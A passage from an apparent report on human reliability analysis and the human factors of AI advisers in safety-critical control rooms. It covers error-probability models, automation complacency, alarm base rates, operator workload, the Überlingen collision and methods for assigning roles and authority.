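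Each score starts as a letter, from A for the best standard in the industry through C for the average to F for the worst practice. Experts convert the letters into numbers by estimating how low and how high the error probability could go. A D becomes 1.67 if they think the worst practice triples the error probability, and 4 if they think it makes it ten times higher. Two teams could therefore agree completely about conditions on a platform and still calculate quite different risks, because their experts estimated different limits.

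Even small changes in these probabilities can matter because crews repeat the work often. Haugen and colleagues report 448 jobs on depressurised oil and gas equipment in one year on Statfjord B, a large production platform. Using invented error rates, crews would make four or five errors a year at 1 percent and about 11 at 2.5 percent. Someone would have to catch each error before it caused a leak.

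#### Adding the management decision

BORA puts all its factors, including time pressure and supervision, on one level. Risk_OMT, a later Norwegian model, arranges them in a network with two levels. Management factors are at the top, working conditions are below them, and only the working conditions directly change the probability of an error. In one of Vatn's examples, the management of tasks influences time pressure. A single poor management decision, like the staffing decision on the imaginary platform, can then worsen several working conditions at once.

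Risk_OMT also allows for uncertainty about the scores. Interviews and surveys still produce a letter score, but the analyst treats it as an imperfect observation of the true condition and calculates with a range of possible values. One term in the model increases the error probability when two or three selected factors are all worse than average, because a tired crew may cope less well with a poor procedure than a rested crew would. Another term represents errors that share a cause.

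The version Vatn describes has separate networks for misjudgements, slips and rule-breaking, but none for tasks that people leave out. Yet in the leak study, people left out the verification about twice as often as they did it badly.

#### Multiplying instead of averaging

BORA's general version and Risk_OMT deal mainly with errors that cause leaks. Petro-HRA is for errors people make after an accident has begun, especially in control rooms, so it suits the case of the gas-leak operator better. Bye, Laumann and colleagues (2016) adapted it from a method for nuclear power plants and describe it in *Petro-HRA, a New Method for Human Reliability Analysis in the Petroleum Industry*.

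Every task starts with a failure probability of 0.01, or one failure in 100 attempts. The analyst multiplies this by a value for each of nine factors: available time, stress, task complexity, training, procedures, the design of screens and controls, the adequacy of the organisation, teamwork, and the physical surroundings. A factor with no effect has the value 1. A good organisation halves the probability, a moderately poor one multiplies it by 10, and a very poor one multiplies it by 50. The analyst caps the result at 1, which means certain failure.

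Two factors can be enough to reach that cap. A moderately poor organisation and moderately poor screens give 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1, even if the other seven factors are normal. Bye and colleagues tell analysts to check whether the result is reasonable and to justify in writing the value they choose for each factor.

### One operator, three answers

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the probability that the platform's operator fails to shut down in time after a real leak. The figures here are illustrative. The base probability is 0.01. Training has weight 0.3 and score 1, workload has weight 0.4 and score 4, and clarity of roles has weight 0.3 and score 2.

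With BORA's formula, the weighted sum is 0.3 + 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.5, which gives a failure probability of 0.025. Multiplying the scores, as in Petro-HRA, gives 8 and a probability of 0.08. IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, combines most of its factors by adding up how far each one exceeds 1, which gives a probability of 0.05.

| Rule | Calculation | Probability of failure | If training also scores 2 |
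|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average (BORA) | 0.01 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 2) | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| Adding the excess over 1 (IDHEAS-ECA) | 0.01 × (1 + 0 + 3 + 1) | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Multiplication (Petro-HRA) | 0.01 × 1 × 4 × 2 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The difference is partly because the scores mean different things. In BORA, a score of 4 describes how much worse the operator would do if every factor were in that condition. Workload has a weight of 0.4, so it moves the result only 40 percent of the way to that level. In Petro-HRA, a value of 4 would be the effect of workload alone, on top of the effects of the other factors. An analyst using both methods properly would not enter the same numbers in each, and Petro-HRA's tables don't include a 4.

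Multiplication implies that a heavy workload adds more errors when the operator is also unsure who decides, whereas addition implies that it adds the same number either way. In *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) looked for the scientific basis of these rules on behalf of the US nuclear regulator. They reviewed the main methods and interviewed eight developers and researchers, who generally said that the form of their calculation, often multiplication, was a historical convention.

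The experiments that Baweja and colleagues reviewed, such as studies of people working in heat and noise together, mostly favoured addition. But many tested only one or two factors, and most of the interviewees believed that factors influence one another, which could justify multiplication. Baweja and colleagues concluded that the question needs more data.

The choice of rule can change a decision. The tenfold limit on the credit for a barrier that needs human activation corresponds to a failure probability of 0.1. In the example, all three rules initially give a result below 0.1. If training also becomes poor, with a score of 2, multiplication gives 0.16, so the operator no longer justifies the full credit, but the other two rules still give results well below 0.1.

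The rules agree more closely on which problem to fix. Returning workload to the industry average reduces the original result to 0.013 with BORA's formula and to 0.02 with the other two. Clarifying roles reduces it only to 0.022 or 0.04. Comparing fixes is closer to how Bye and colleagues intend the numbers to be used, since they say the main purpose is to find which tasks are most sensitive to error and which factors influence them most.

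But even the ranking depends on judgement. If the experts had weighted workload at 0.1 and clarity of roles at 0.6, BORA's formula would have ranked clarity of roles first.

#### Where the numbers come from

BORA's industry averages for the causes of leaks come mainly from leaks that companies reported to the regulator. Experts supplied the weights and the best and worst cases, and often have to supply the scores too. Zhen and colleagues write that relevant data are often limited and that experts sometimes find it hard to give a precise value. Their method lets experts give a range instead, which shows the uncertainty better but adds no observations.

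In Petro-HRA, the analyst chooses the level of each factor after visiting the site, interviewing operators and going through the task with them. In 2020, Equinor funded an update of the method that drew on ten earlier analyses and interviews with users. *The Petro-HRA Project*, a page from IFE, the Norwegian research institute that led the original work, describes the update's clearer guidance and new examples. These should help analysts choose levels more consistently, but they do not show whether the multipliers are right.

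None of these methods was calibrated on people working with AI, and the industry has no collection of AI incidents to calibrate them on now. Petro-HRA's nine factors do not include the reliability of an automated adviser, so an analyst could count a misleading recommendation as a problem with the screens or as added complexity, which have different multipliers. For the gas-leak adviser, a result of 0.025 or 0.08 is therefore best read as probably a few failures in every hundred leaks, mostly because of workload, with considerable doubt about the failure rate.

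### Accidents that do not follow a chain

All these methods require someone to list the tasks, factors and barriers beforehand. Some safety researchers think the worst accidents cannot be foreseen this way. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and where trouble spreads too fast for people to stop it. More safety devices can make things worse, because they add parts that can interact. Researchers who take a systems approach to safety similarly argue that an accident can happen when every component works as specified but the components interact badly.

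In *Organising AI for safety*, Gazos, Kahn and colleagues (2025) apply organisational theories of this kind to AI. They argue that design principles for safe AI tend to treat the AI system in isolation and rarely consider harm that arises when it interacts with other technical components. They derive five descriptors from these theories that designers can use to look for structural vulnerabilities. They try these out on proposals for using AI to run critical functions in advanced microgrids, which are small electricity networks that can operate separately from the main grid.

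A similar problem could arise on the gas platform. Suppose the developers retrain the adviser every year on the operators' decisions. The operators increasingly follow its advice, so the new training data mostly repeat the adviser's earlier judgements, and its measured accuracy rises. Maintenance planners see fewer confirmed faults in the detectors and calibrate them less often, which makes the signals worse. Everyone has acted reasonably on the information they had, and no barrier has visibly failed. Anyone who lists the adviser, the operator and the detectors as separate items could miss the loop that connects them.

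Barrier analysts reply that their approach is broader than its critics suppose. Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, describes how the concept began with a model of accidents as harmful releases of energy and widened to combine different types of barrier. Ringstad and colleagues call their framework systemic because it describes the technical, human and organisational factors in each barrier and is specific to the installation. They also see similarities with resilience engineering, which studies how organisations adapt to changing and unexpected conditions. They acknowledge that practical tools for applying the framework to AI still need work.

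Risk_OMT answers the criticism that barrier analysis ignores organisations, but it handles interactions less well. It can represent factors that make one another worse, but only in groups of two or three that the analyst has selected. Influence in its network runs one way, from management to working conditions to errors, so it cannot represent the retraining loop.

The systems approach offers less help with ordinary decisions. A manager deciding whether one operator is enough on the night shift needs to know what that operator has to do, how quickly, and how likely a failure is. Gazos and colleagues demonstrated their descriptors on proposals from the research literature, so their study cannot show whether designers who use the descriptors have fewer accidents.

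In practice, the two approaches can find the same faults. On Askepott, the applications that were cut off from Novos's alarms could each have worked as intended while the driller received no warning. Systems theorists worry about this kind of interaction. Inspectors enforcing barrier-based regulations found the fault, but only after the rig had started using the system.

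## Work design and the tasks left to people

When a company automates part of a job, the work left to people can be harder than the original job. On the imaginary gas platform, the control-room operator used to judge every alarm from the detector signals. Once the AI adviser handles the clear cases, the operator is left with the doubtful ones. The operator also has to notice the adviser's mistakes and take over when it stops working, which could happen in the middle of a leak.

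In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a system makes the people who remain in it more important. They do the tasks nobody could automate, with less practice, and spend the time in between monitoring, which people do badly. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) explains that designers often see automation as the cure for human error and try to remove people from the system as far as possible.

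Forty years later, Endsley (2023) argued in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that all of this applies to AI too. Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, is best known for her research on situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it implies and what is likely to happen next. Her "automation conundrum" is that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely operators are to notice critical information and take over successfully.

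An AI model that has learned from data has no readable rules, and retraining may change its behaviour and leave operators' understanding of it out of date. Operators also find it hard to tell when they need to pay more attention, or which situations the training left out. When the model gives a fluent written answer, the fluency hides many of the clues people use to judge whether information is reliable. The first of Endsley's five ironies of AI, its limited intelligence, described the systems of 2023 and has dated quickly, but the other four get worse as AI improves.

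A better model can still make the plant safer in routine conditions, even if its operator becomes less attentive. Suppose a model misses 5 percent of dangerous events and its operator catches half of those misses, so 2.5 percent of events get past both. A better model misses 1 percent, but its less attentive operator catches only a tenth of those misses, so 0.9 percent get past both. If unusual conditions make either model miss 20 percent of events, however, 10 percent get past the first operator and 18 percent get past the second. The psychologist Chris Wickens, cited by Endsley, calls this pattern the "lumberjack effect": automation improves routine performance but can make rare failures worse.

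Endsley cites a study that found 26 automation-related accidents among major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing. The count leaves out accidents that automation prevented, so it is weak evidence of automation's overall effect on safety.

### Losing attention while monitoring

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth tested how long people can keep watching for rare signals. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the second.

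*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites recent research that also found that the longer people monitor a system that rarely fails, the worse they get at it. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, Endsley says that people find it especially hard to concentrate when an AI system is working well. Ludvigsen, the Equinor safety specialist, told the authority that people get bored and trust systems too much. His example was drivers in eastern Norway who follow their GPS onto ski trails that serve as roads in summer. Some see that they are on a ski trail but keep driving until the car can go no further.

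Alerts are meant to spare operators from watching constantly, but when dangerous events are rare, most alerts can be false even if the model is good. Suppose one in every 1,000 checks a model makes of a plant coincides with a real event. The model detects 95 percent of real events and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other checks. In 100,000 checks, it detects 95 of the 100 real events and raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 checks. Only 95 of its 1,094 alerts, or about 9 percent, are real.

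| Real events | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 checks | 95% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 checks | 99% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 checks | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 checks | 95% | 1% | 0.1% |

Raising the detection rate to 99 percent hardly changes the share of alerts that are real, whereas cutting false alarms to a tenth raises it to about half. The last row is closer to the case of gas leaks, which are very rare. An operator who has dismissed hundreds of false alerts has good reason to expect the next one to be false, so telling them to be more vigilant is unlikely to help much. Developers can usually reduce false alarms by making the model less sensitive, but it then misses more real events, and an operator who looks only when alerted will miss those too.

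### Losing track of the situation

An operator can be alert and still not know what the plant is doing. Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective*, heard this complaint when they interviewed 27 professionals about two Norwegian projects to automate drilling. Interviewees said that operators could lose track of what the automation would do next. When a system reached its operating limits, it switched itself off, and the operator had to decide what to do without a good grasp of the situation.

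In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested AI support in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. They divided 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four equal groups and analysed data from 87 of them. The first group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second also had a system that prioritised alarms, and the third had that system and on-screen procedures. The fourth had all of this and an AI tool that detected faults early, warned of the consequences and suggested a short list of steps.

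Each participant handled three faults. In the two simpler scenarios, a fault threatened the pressure in a methanol tank. The group with the AI tool reacted faster, restored the pressure sooner and had fewer alarms than the group with on-screen procedures alone. In the second scenario, the AI group also set the controls more accurately and had better outcomes. This is good evidence that AI can help people respond to a fault, at least when they are expecting one. The fault began one minute into each scenario, so the experiment did not test how people respond after hours of quiet monitoring.

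The same research group looked at situation awareness in 48 participants, 25 of whom had the AI tool. The two groups rated their own awareness similarly after each scenario. But when the researchers interrupted the scenarios to ask about the plant's present and future state, they found lower awareness among participants with the tool. In the first scenario, participants with the tool took about 107 seconds on average to switch to manual control, compared with 276 seconds for the others. The researchers suggested that people who worked through the ordinary procedures took longer but came to understand the situation better.

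The mismatch between the two measures fits earlier research. Endsley's review of 37 studies found that people's ratings of their own situation awareness matched objective tests very poorly. She also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46 percent believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45 percent reported becoming more complacent. A company that asks its operators whether they still feel in control may therefore get sincere but wrong answers.

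AI advice can also change how an operator looks for information. People tend to start from a recommendation and then gather evidence for or against it, which makes them more likely to confirm it. On the gas platform, an operator who has read "probably false alarm" may look for signs of a faulty sensor before looking for signs of gas. The operator's judgement is then less independent of the model than it appears. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which even experts relied too much on AI, especially on tasks slightly outside their expertise.

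### Overload at the worst moment

In the third and hardest scenario of the formaldehyde experiment, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms. Participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, the time a colleague in the plant supposedly needed for the repair. Participants with the AI tool acknowledged more alarms, but Amazu and colleagues found no significant reduction in their errors or improvement in the outcome for the plant. The developers had modelled only part of the process for this scenario, so a more complete tool might have helped more.

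A simpler aid, prioritised alarms, did better. In the alarm flood, the group that had them made fewer errors than the group with ordinary alarms, but set the controls less accurately. The result on errors is tentative because the researchers tested more than 30 differences between these two groups, and one or two would probably look significant by chance.

Some evidence suggests that AI support reduces mental effort. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) used the same simulator and measured the pupil size of 41 participants, because pupils widen when people think hard. In the alarm flood, average pupil diameter was about 3.3 millimetres with the AI tool and 3.6 without it, and the difference across all three scenarios was statistically significant. Heart rate and skin measurements showed no significant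 difference. The smaller pupils may mean that the tool removed unnecessary work, or that people were thinking less about the plant, which would fit the lower situation awareness.

*Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system* reports a test of the system in simulated emergencies with severely injured patients. Eighteen participants completed 30 scenarios with computer support, and seven others completed 10 without it. The two groups' average workload scores were almost identical, at 35.0 with support and 34.7 without. The researchers found no objective improvement in performance, although several participants said the system made them more confident.

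Automation can also increase the strain by removing the easy work. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, described a call centre that had automated its simple calls. Without easy calls as a break between difficult ones, the staff became more stressed and anxious. This is one case without published numbers, but operators could have the same experience if an AI adviser cleared every routine alarm.

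#### How a manageable average becomes a queue

Suppose an operator on a gas platform receives 12 alerts an hour and needs four minutes to deal with each. The alerts take up 48 minutes of every hour, or 80 percent of the operator's time, which in theory leaves 12 minutes free.

But alerts don't arrive at even intervals. If they come at random, 16 or more will arrive in about one hour out of six, which is more than an hour's work. If the operator takes them in order, an alert will wait about eight minutes on average before the operator starts on it. With only six alerts an hour, the average wait would be a little over one minute. Real waits are likely to be longer, because alarms come in clusters when something goes wrong.

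If the company then doubles the number of units the operator supervises, and each unit produces as many alerts as before, the operator gets 24 alerts an hour. Handling them all would take 96 minutes, or 160 percent of the available time, so the backlog would grow by nine alerts every hour. In practice the operator would start to skip alerts or spend less time on each.

The operator could supervise twice as many units with the original workload only if AI halved either the number of alerts per unit or the time each alert takes. If only the number of alerts per unit fell, the wait would still average about eight minutes, because the total number of alerts would not change.

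### Fewer people, more equipment

Companies often introduce AI partly so that the same staff can handle more. *One size does not fit all* points out that an operator who once controlled one component by hand may now have to monitor three automated systems.

In a recent example, ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, and the oilfield services company SLB have introduced an AI platform for monitoring drilling on more than 120 rigs. According to MarineLink's *ADNOC, SLB Deploy AI Platform to Manage Drilling Operations* (2026), it reduces engineering effort by 30 to 40 percent and lets engineers support two to three times more rigs "while maintaining effective oversight". This is a company claim, without published measurements of the engineers' workload or of what they miss. It is not evidence of harm, and the platform may well improve safety, since the companies also say that it identifies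 problems earlier and cuts incident response times by 4 to 12 hours.

However, the two figures are hard to reconcile. If the work per rig falls by 40 percent, an engineer can cover about 1.7 times as many rigs with the same total workload. Covering twice as many would require a 50 percent cut, and covering three times as many would require 67 percent. The companies may be measuring different kinds of work, or the engineers may have had time to spare. Otherwise, covering the extra rigs would take more time than the platform saves. An outsider would need to know how busy the engineers are when several rigs have trouble at once.

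In road transport, it is also unclear how many automated vehicles one person can manage remotely. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of people who assist automated vehicles remotely at road works, cites earlier researchers who raised this question and asked how many extra operators a centre needs when one vehicle requires someone's full attention. A person who can comfortably watch ten vehicles may have to stop watching nine of them to help the other one.

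A wider span can work if colleagues are available. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) describes a nuclear control room in which one operator controls two or more reactors. The room has three reactor operators, one operator for the non-nuclear side of the plant and a shift supervisor who coordinates them. The researchers had real operators work through simulated scenarios and rate their workload and situation awareness after each one. A company could use the same approach to test a wider span before cutting staff.

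Evidence on this point is weaker than on the others. In the studies of AI support in the formaldehyde plant, each person ran one plant, with and without the tool. The studies did not test the arrangement many companies want, in which one person with AI does the work that two people did without it. A tool might help someone run one plant better without enabling them to do the work of two people.

### Studying the job before buying the tool

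A task analysis sets out what people have to do, in what order, with what information and how quickly. If a company does this analysis before it buys an AI system, it can see which tasks will be left to people and whether one person can do them during an emergency.

The two automated drilling projects that Holen and colleagues studied gave little attention to task analysis, workload or the scenarios operators might face. Human factors specialists said that projects often left their subject to the last 10 percent of the work, when it was too late to change the basic design. "Too many alarms" was a common complaint, and projects did not always budget for fitting new alarms into the existing alarm system. Some suppliers said that nobody would need training once robots arrived.

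In an earlier project, developers built a pipe-handling robot without involving its users enough. The drilling crew refused to use it, and the company sent it back to shore. One of the two projects avoided some of these problems by involving users early, under a contract without a fixed price, which let the team respond to needs as they emerged. This evidence comes from interviews about a few projects, so it can show how neglecting users' work causes trouble, but not how much a task analysis improves safety.

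A larger study of AI failures at work also traces many of them to design choices. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) examined 214 incidents from a public database. They surveyed 202 workers about the traits they would want AI to have in similar tasks, such as being fast or explainable. A language model then read news reports of each incident and judged whether the AI had shown the opposite of a trait workers wanted and whether the incident would have happened without that mismatch. By this method, mismatches contributed to 179 of the incidents, or 84 percent. The most common mismatch was an AI that gave basic answers when workers wanted precise ones.

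The 84 percent figure should be treated with caution because the surveyed workers were not the people involved in the incidents. The study also left out AI systems that caused no incident, so it can't show whether mismatches of this kind raise the risk of one. Many of the cases come from legal work and recruitment, where typical failures include invented court decisions and unexplained dismissals. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attribute 74 percent of the mismatched tasks to developers, but they infer this from a survey of other developers, not from design records for the systems involved.

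Testing people and AI together gives more direct evidence about a particular tool. Endsley recommends testing them under realistic conditions before any safety-critical use, and again when the AI changes. Equinor's simulator test of its control-room assistant shows the value of such testing, because the company dropped the tool before anyone depended on it.

### Protecting attention and spare capacity

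The research on monitoring supports limiting how long one person watches an automated system, which neither of the audited Norwegian rigs had done. It doesn't provide a single limit for every control room, because the decline in attention depends on the task. A company could look for its own limit by running a long, quiet shift in a simulator and introducing a fault near the end. A new operator also needs time to understand the situation, so a handover in the middle of a disturbance could do more harm than keeping the same person on for another half-hour.

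Staffing for peaks means deciding how many people the busiest hours require and making sure they can get there in time. The waiting-time calculation supports this, but it is only arithmetic, and the studies of AI support did not test different staffing levels. Prioritising alarms can relieve some of the pressure, although the formaldehyde experiment provides only tentative support for this. A company could also keep the second operator until records from real shifts show how the AI has changed both peak and average workload.

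Active tasks are meant to keep operators involved. Endsley recommends dividing the work so that people keep meaningful roles and maintain their expertise. On the gas platform, the operator could judge some alarms from the raw signals before seeing the adviser's recommendation. That would reduce the recommendation's influence on the operator and show the company how often their judgement differs from it. Displays that show what the AI detects and is about to do can also help. Endsley cites two large reviews in which such transparency improved situation awareness and made it easier for people to stay involved.

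Active tasks take time, though, and an operator in an alarm flood has none to spare. The study of situation awareness in the formaldehyde plant therefore suggested using the ordinary procedures when time allows and the AI tool when it does not. But in the study's own experiment, the tool helped least in the alarm flood, when the participants were under the most pressure. Before a company relies on AI in its busiest moments, it needs to test the tool under those conditions, with the number of operators it plans to have on shift.

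## Unclear roles and authority

Even with enough people in the control room, a crew can react too slowly because nobody is sure whose decision it is. A person performing a barrier task needs a role that defines what they must do, what they may decide without asking anyone, what they need to know, and how much time they have.

Roles can be faulty in three ways. One is that nobody is responsible for a task. On the imaginary gas platform, the developers may assume that the operators will notice if the AI adviser's ratings get worse, while the operators assume that the developers are checking. The ratings could then get worse for months without anyone checking them. The crew of Transocean Enabler had a milder version of this problem when they disagreed about who was responsible for the digital record of the drillstring.

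Another fault is that two parties are responsible for the same task and have conflicting authority. If the operator and the platform manager can both decide whether to stop production, the shutdown may come late or not at all, because each waits for the other or one cancels what the other has started.

A company can also give a task to someone who lacks the information, time or power to do it. If operators are supposed to overrule the adviser but cannot see the raw detector signals, they have nothing to base a different judgement on. Even operators who can see the signals may need permission to shut down, in which case they must first reach someone who can give it. In both cases the human safeguard is much weaker in practice than it appears in the company's documents.

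### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Both aircraft also had a working collision-avoidance system called TCAS. In the last minute, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, but TCAS issued an instruction to climb.

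TCAS tracked nearby aircraft by their radio signals and applied fixed rules, so it was not AI. At that altitude, it warned the crew of other traffic when a possible conflict was 48 seconds away and issued an instruction at 35 seconds. The systems on the two aircraft coordinated their instructions so that one crew would climb and the other descend. The accident is still relevant to AI because the crew had only seconds to choose between a machine's instruction and a person's.

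*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency (BFU), reconstructs the events from flight recorders, radar data and radio recordings. Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet on crossing paths.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | A conflict alarm sounds at the neighbouring control centre in Karlsruhe. |
| 103 | The last moment at which a normal descent would have kept the aircraft the required distance apart. |
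| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic. |
| 43 | The Zurich controller begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend. |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts down. TCAS issues "climb" to its crew and "descend" to the Boeing's. |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, then gives the wrong direction for the other aircraft. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports that it is descending on a TCAS instruction. The controller does not hear. |
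| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" to the Tupolev's crew, which continues to descend. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

A copilot with no official duties on the Tupolev that night pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. BFU assumed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions because the system did not transmit them to the ground. He thought he had solved the problem and turned to another screen.

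The crew could have found support in the written rules for following either TCAS or the controller. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow its instructions when they conflicted with a controller's. The Tupolev's manual ranked controllers' instructions and the crew's own lookout above TCAS, yet prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction. The procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, left pilots free to use their best judgement.

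The controller's own role was also badly arranged. He was doing the work of three positions at two workstations with separate radio frequencies. The second controller on the night shift had gone to rest about 20 minutes earlier, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. During the last five minutes, the controller concentrated mainly on a delayed Airbus approaching another airport. Maintenance work had disabled the direct telephone lines and, without his knowledge, a visual warning that would have alerted him to the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision. A manager, a system manager and another controller were in the room to help with the maintenance, but nobody had told him what their tasks were.

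BFU found that the immediate causes were the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS instruction. It also blamed the contradictory rules and the night staffing.

An earlier warning came in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided after a trainee controller's instruction conflicted with TCAS (Albright, 2012, *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*). US rules already gave TCAS priority. Three months after Überlingen, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots everywhere to follow TCAS, whatever a controller had told them. ICAO changed its rules to require this in November 2003, according to *Überlingen*, an article by the aviation company MiGFlug. BFU also recommended that TCAS instructions appear automatically on controllers' screens and that Zurich keep at least two controllers on active duty at all times.

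TCAS had a good claim to authority in the last half-minute because it recalculated the danger every second and coordinated with the other aircraft, which the controller could not do. A company would need evidence of a comparable advantage before giving an AI adviser priority over an operator.

### Finding the gaps on paper

Nobody had assessed the risks of the maintenance work or of the night shift in Zurich. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for finding faulty roles in safety-critical systems that use AI before an accident happens.

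The method starts from the sentence "actor A is responsible for occurrence O". An actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system. An occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission, and an asterisk marks occurrences attributed to an AI. "Responsible" can mean that the actor has the task, helped cause the outcome, is legally liable or is morally responsible. An AI system can have a task and cause harm, but Ryan and colleagues do not treat it as legally or morally responsible.

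A team of specialists first lists the people, institutions and AI systems involved in operating the system, along with their tasks and the resources they use, such as data and warnings. It then adds the people and tasks involved in development. The team draws these as a diagram, with rectangles for occurrences, document symbols for resources and a different symbol for each type of actor. Labelled arrows show who is responsible for a task, who uses its result and who is subordinate to whom. On the gas platform, one arrow would run from the adviser to "rating the alarm*". The operator uses the resulting rating in "ordering the shutdown".

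Next, the team goes through the diagram with a list of guidewords, a technique borrowed from chemical plant safety. "Missing" means a task that nobody does, "duplicated/conflict" one that two actors do in incompatible ways, "misassigned" one given to the wrong person, and "overloaded" one given to someone with too much to do. Other guidewords, such as "insufficient", "late" and "incorrect", concern performance. For each problem, the team works out the effect on safety and then adds, moves or changes tasks. For instance, applying "late" to the adviser's rating would show that a slow rating leaves the operator less time to shut down.

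Ryan and colleagues tried the method on two cases. The first was the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A test car with Uber's automated driving system hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The researchers drew the planned tasks and then marked the failures that official investigators had found. The software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and lost track of her path each time, so its warning came late. The safety driver, who was meant to take over in an emergency, was distracted. The diagram links these failures to Uber's insufficient risk analysis and limited monitoring of drivers' attention. The driver had to make up for weaknesses in other people's work and had little time to do it.

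The second case examined a tool that the researchers were still developing for doctors. It predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, within six months. The analysis showed that nobody was assigned to check the quality of the software used to build the model. When a prediction was wrong or conflicted with the doctor's view, the proposed remedies included talking to the patient, studying the model's explanation and relying on clinical expertise. These extra tasks could lengthen consultations and overload the doctor.

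In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues used a later version of the method and found another gap in the diabetes tool. Clinic staff kept the patient records for treatment, so nobody had been responsible for making them suitable for training an AI. Patients from less deprived backgrounds had 20 times as many records as those from more deprived ones. About 15 percent of the data on the more deprived patients was missing, compared with about 5 percent for the others. The researchers gave the developer the new task of compensating for these differences. They also argued that the charts many projects use to list who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed are too coarse for the long supply chains behind AI.

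The evidence for the method is limited. The Tempe analysis started from failures investigators had already identified, and the diabetes analysis concerned the researchers' own product. In the later paper, Ryan and colleagues report positive first reactions from experts but say the method still needs a formal study with safety practitioners or a trial on a real system. They have shown that it can reveal unassigned tasks, but not that it reveals more than an ordinary review would or that it prevents accidents.

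### How aviation grades authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how work and authority are divided between the AI and its users. EASA (2026) describes four levels in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities. The examples on the right apply these levels to the gas platform.

| Level | Division of authority | Possible form on the gas platform |
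|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions. | A model tidies old detector data for the archive. |
| 1 | The AI assists people, who decide. | The adviser rates the alarm and the operator decides whether to shut down. |
| 2 | The AI cooperates with people and can decide or act automatically under their oversight. | The model starts the shutdown and the operator can stop it. |
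| 3 | The AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time. | The model handles leaks on a platform with nobody in the control room. |

EASA is still developing the rules that will accompany these levels. It published guidance for Level 2 in March 2024 and proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed new issue of its guidance that covers Level 3, where the human user may be in a remote location or absent. The consultation ran until 12 August.

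The levels help identify changes that require new roles. Moving the gas-leak model from Level 1 to Level 2 may take only a small software change, but the operator's job changes from starting a shutdown to deciding whether to stop one. If the operator does nothing, the shutdown now goes ahead, whereas before the gas would have kept flowing.

A level does not specify which person holds the remaining authority, or what happens when two people disagree. EASA therefore suggests that authorities also ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions, and who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. It warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

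### When advice becomes the default

A system can also gain authority without any change to its software, if people come to treat its advice as the normal choice. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) found examples of this in *From Tool to Agent*, an interview study of 16 US workers: six in healthcare, five in finance, and five in management or in jobs where software scheduled the work. Each had used a decision system for at least three months and demonstrated it during an interview of about 90 minutes. The researchers counted rule-based systems as AI, so the findings are not limited to models that learn from data.

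They distinguish three roles for these systems. As an "assistant", the system advises and the worker decides. The doctors worked this way, and they most needed help checking the advice. One radiologist wanted the system to warn when the quality of a scan might make its advice less reliable. Experienced doctors wanted brief signals they could compare with their own judgement, while trainees needed fuller explanations.

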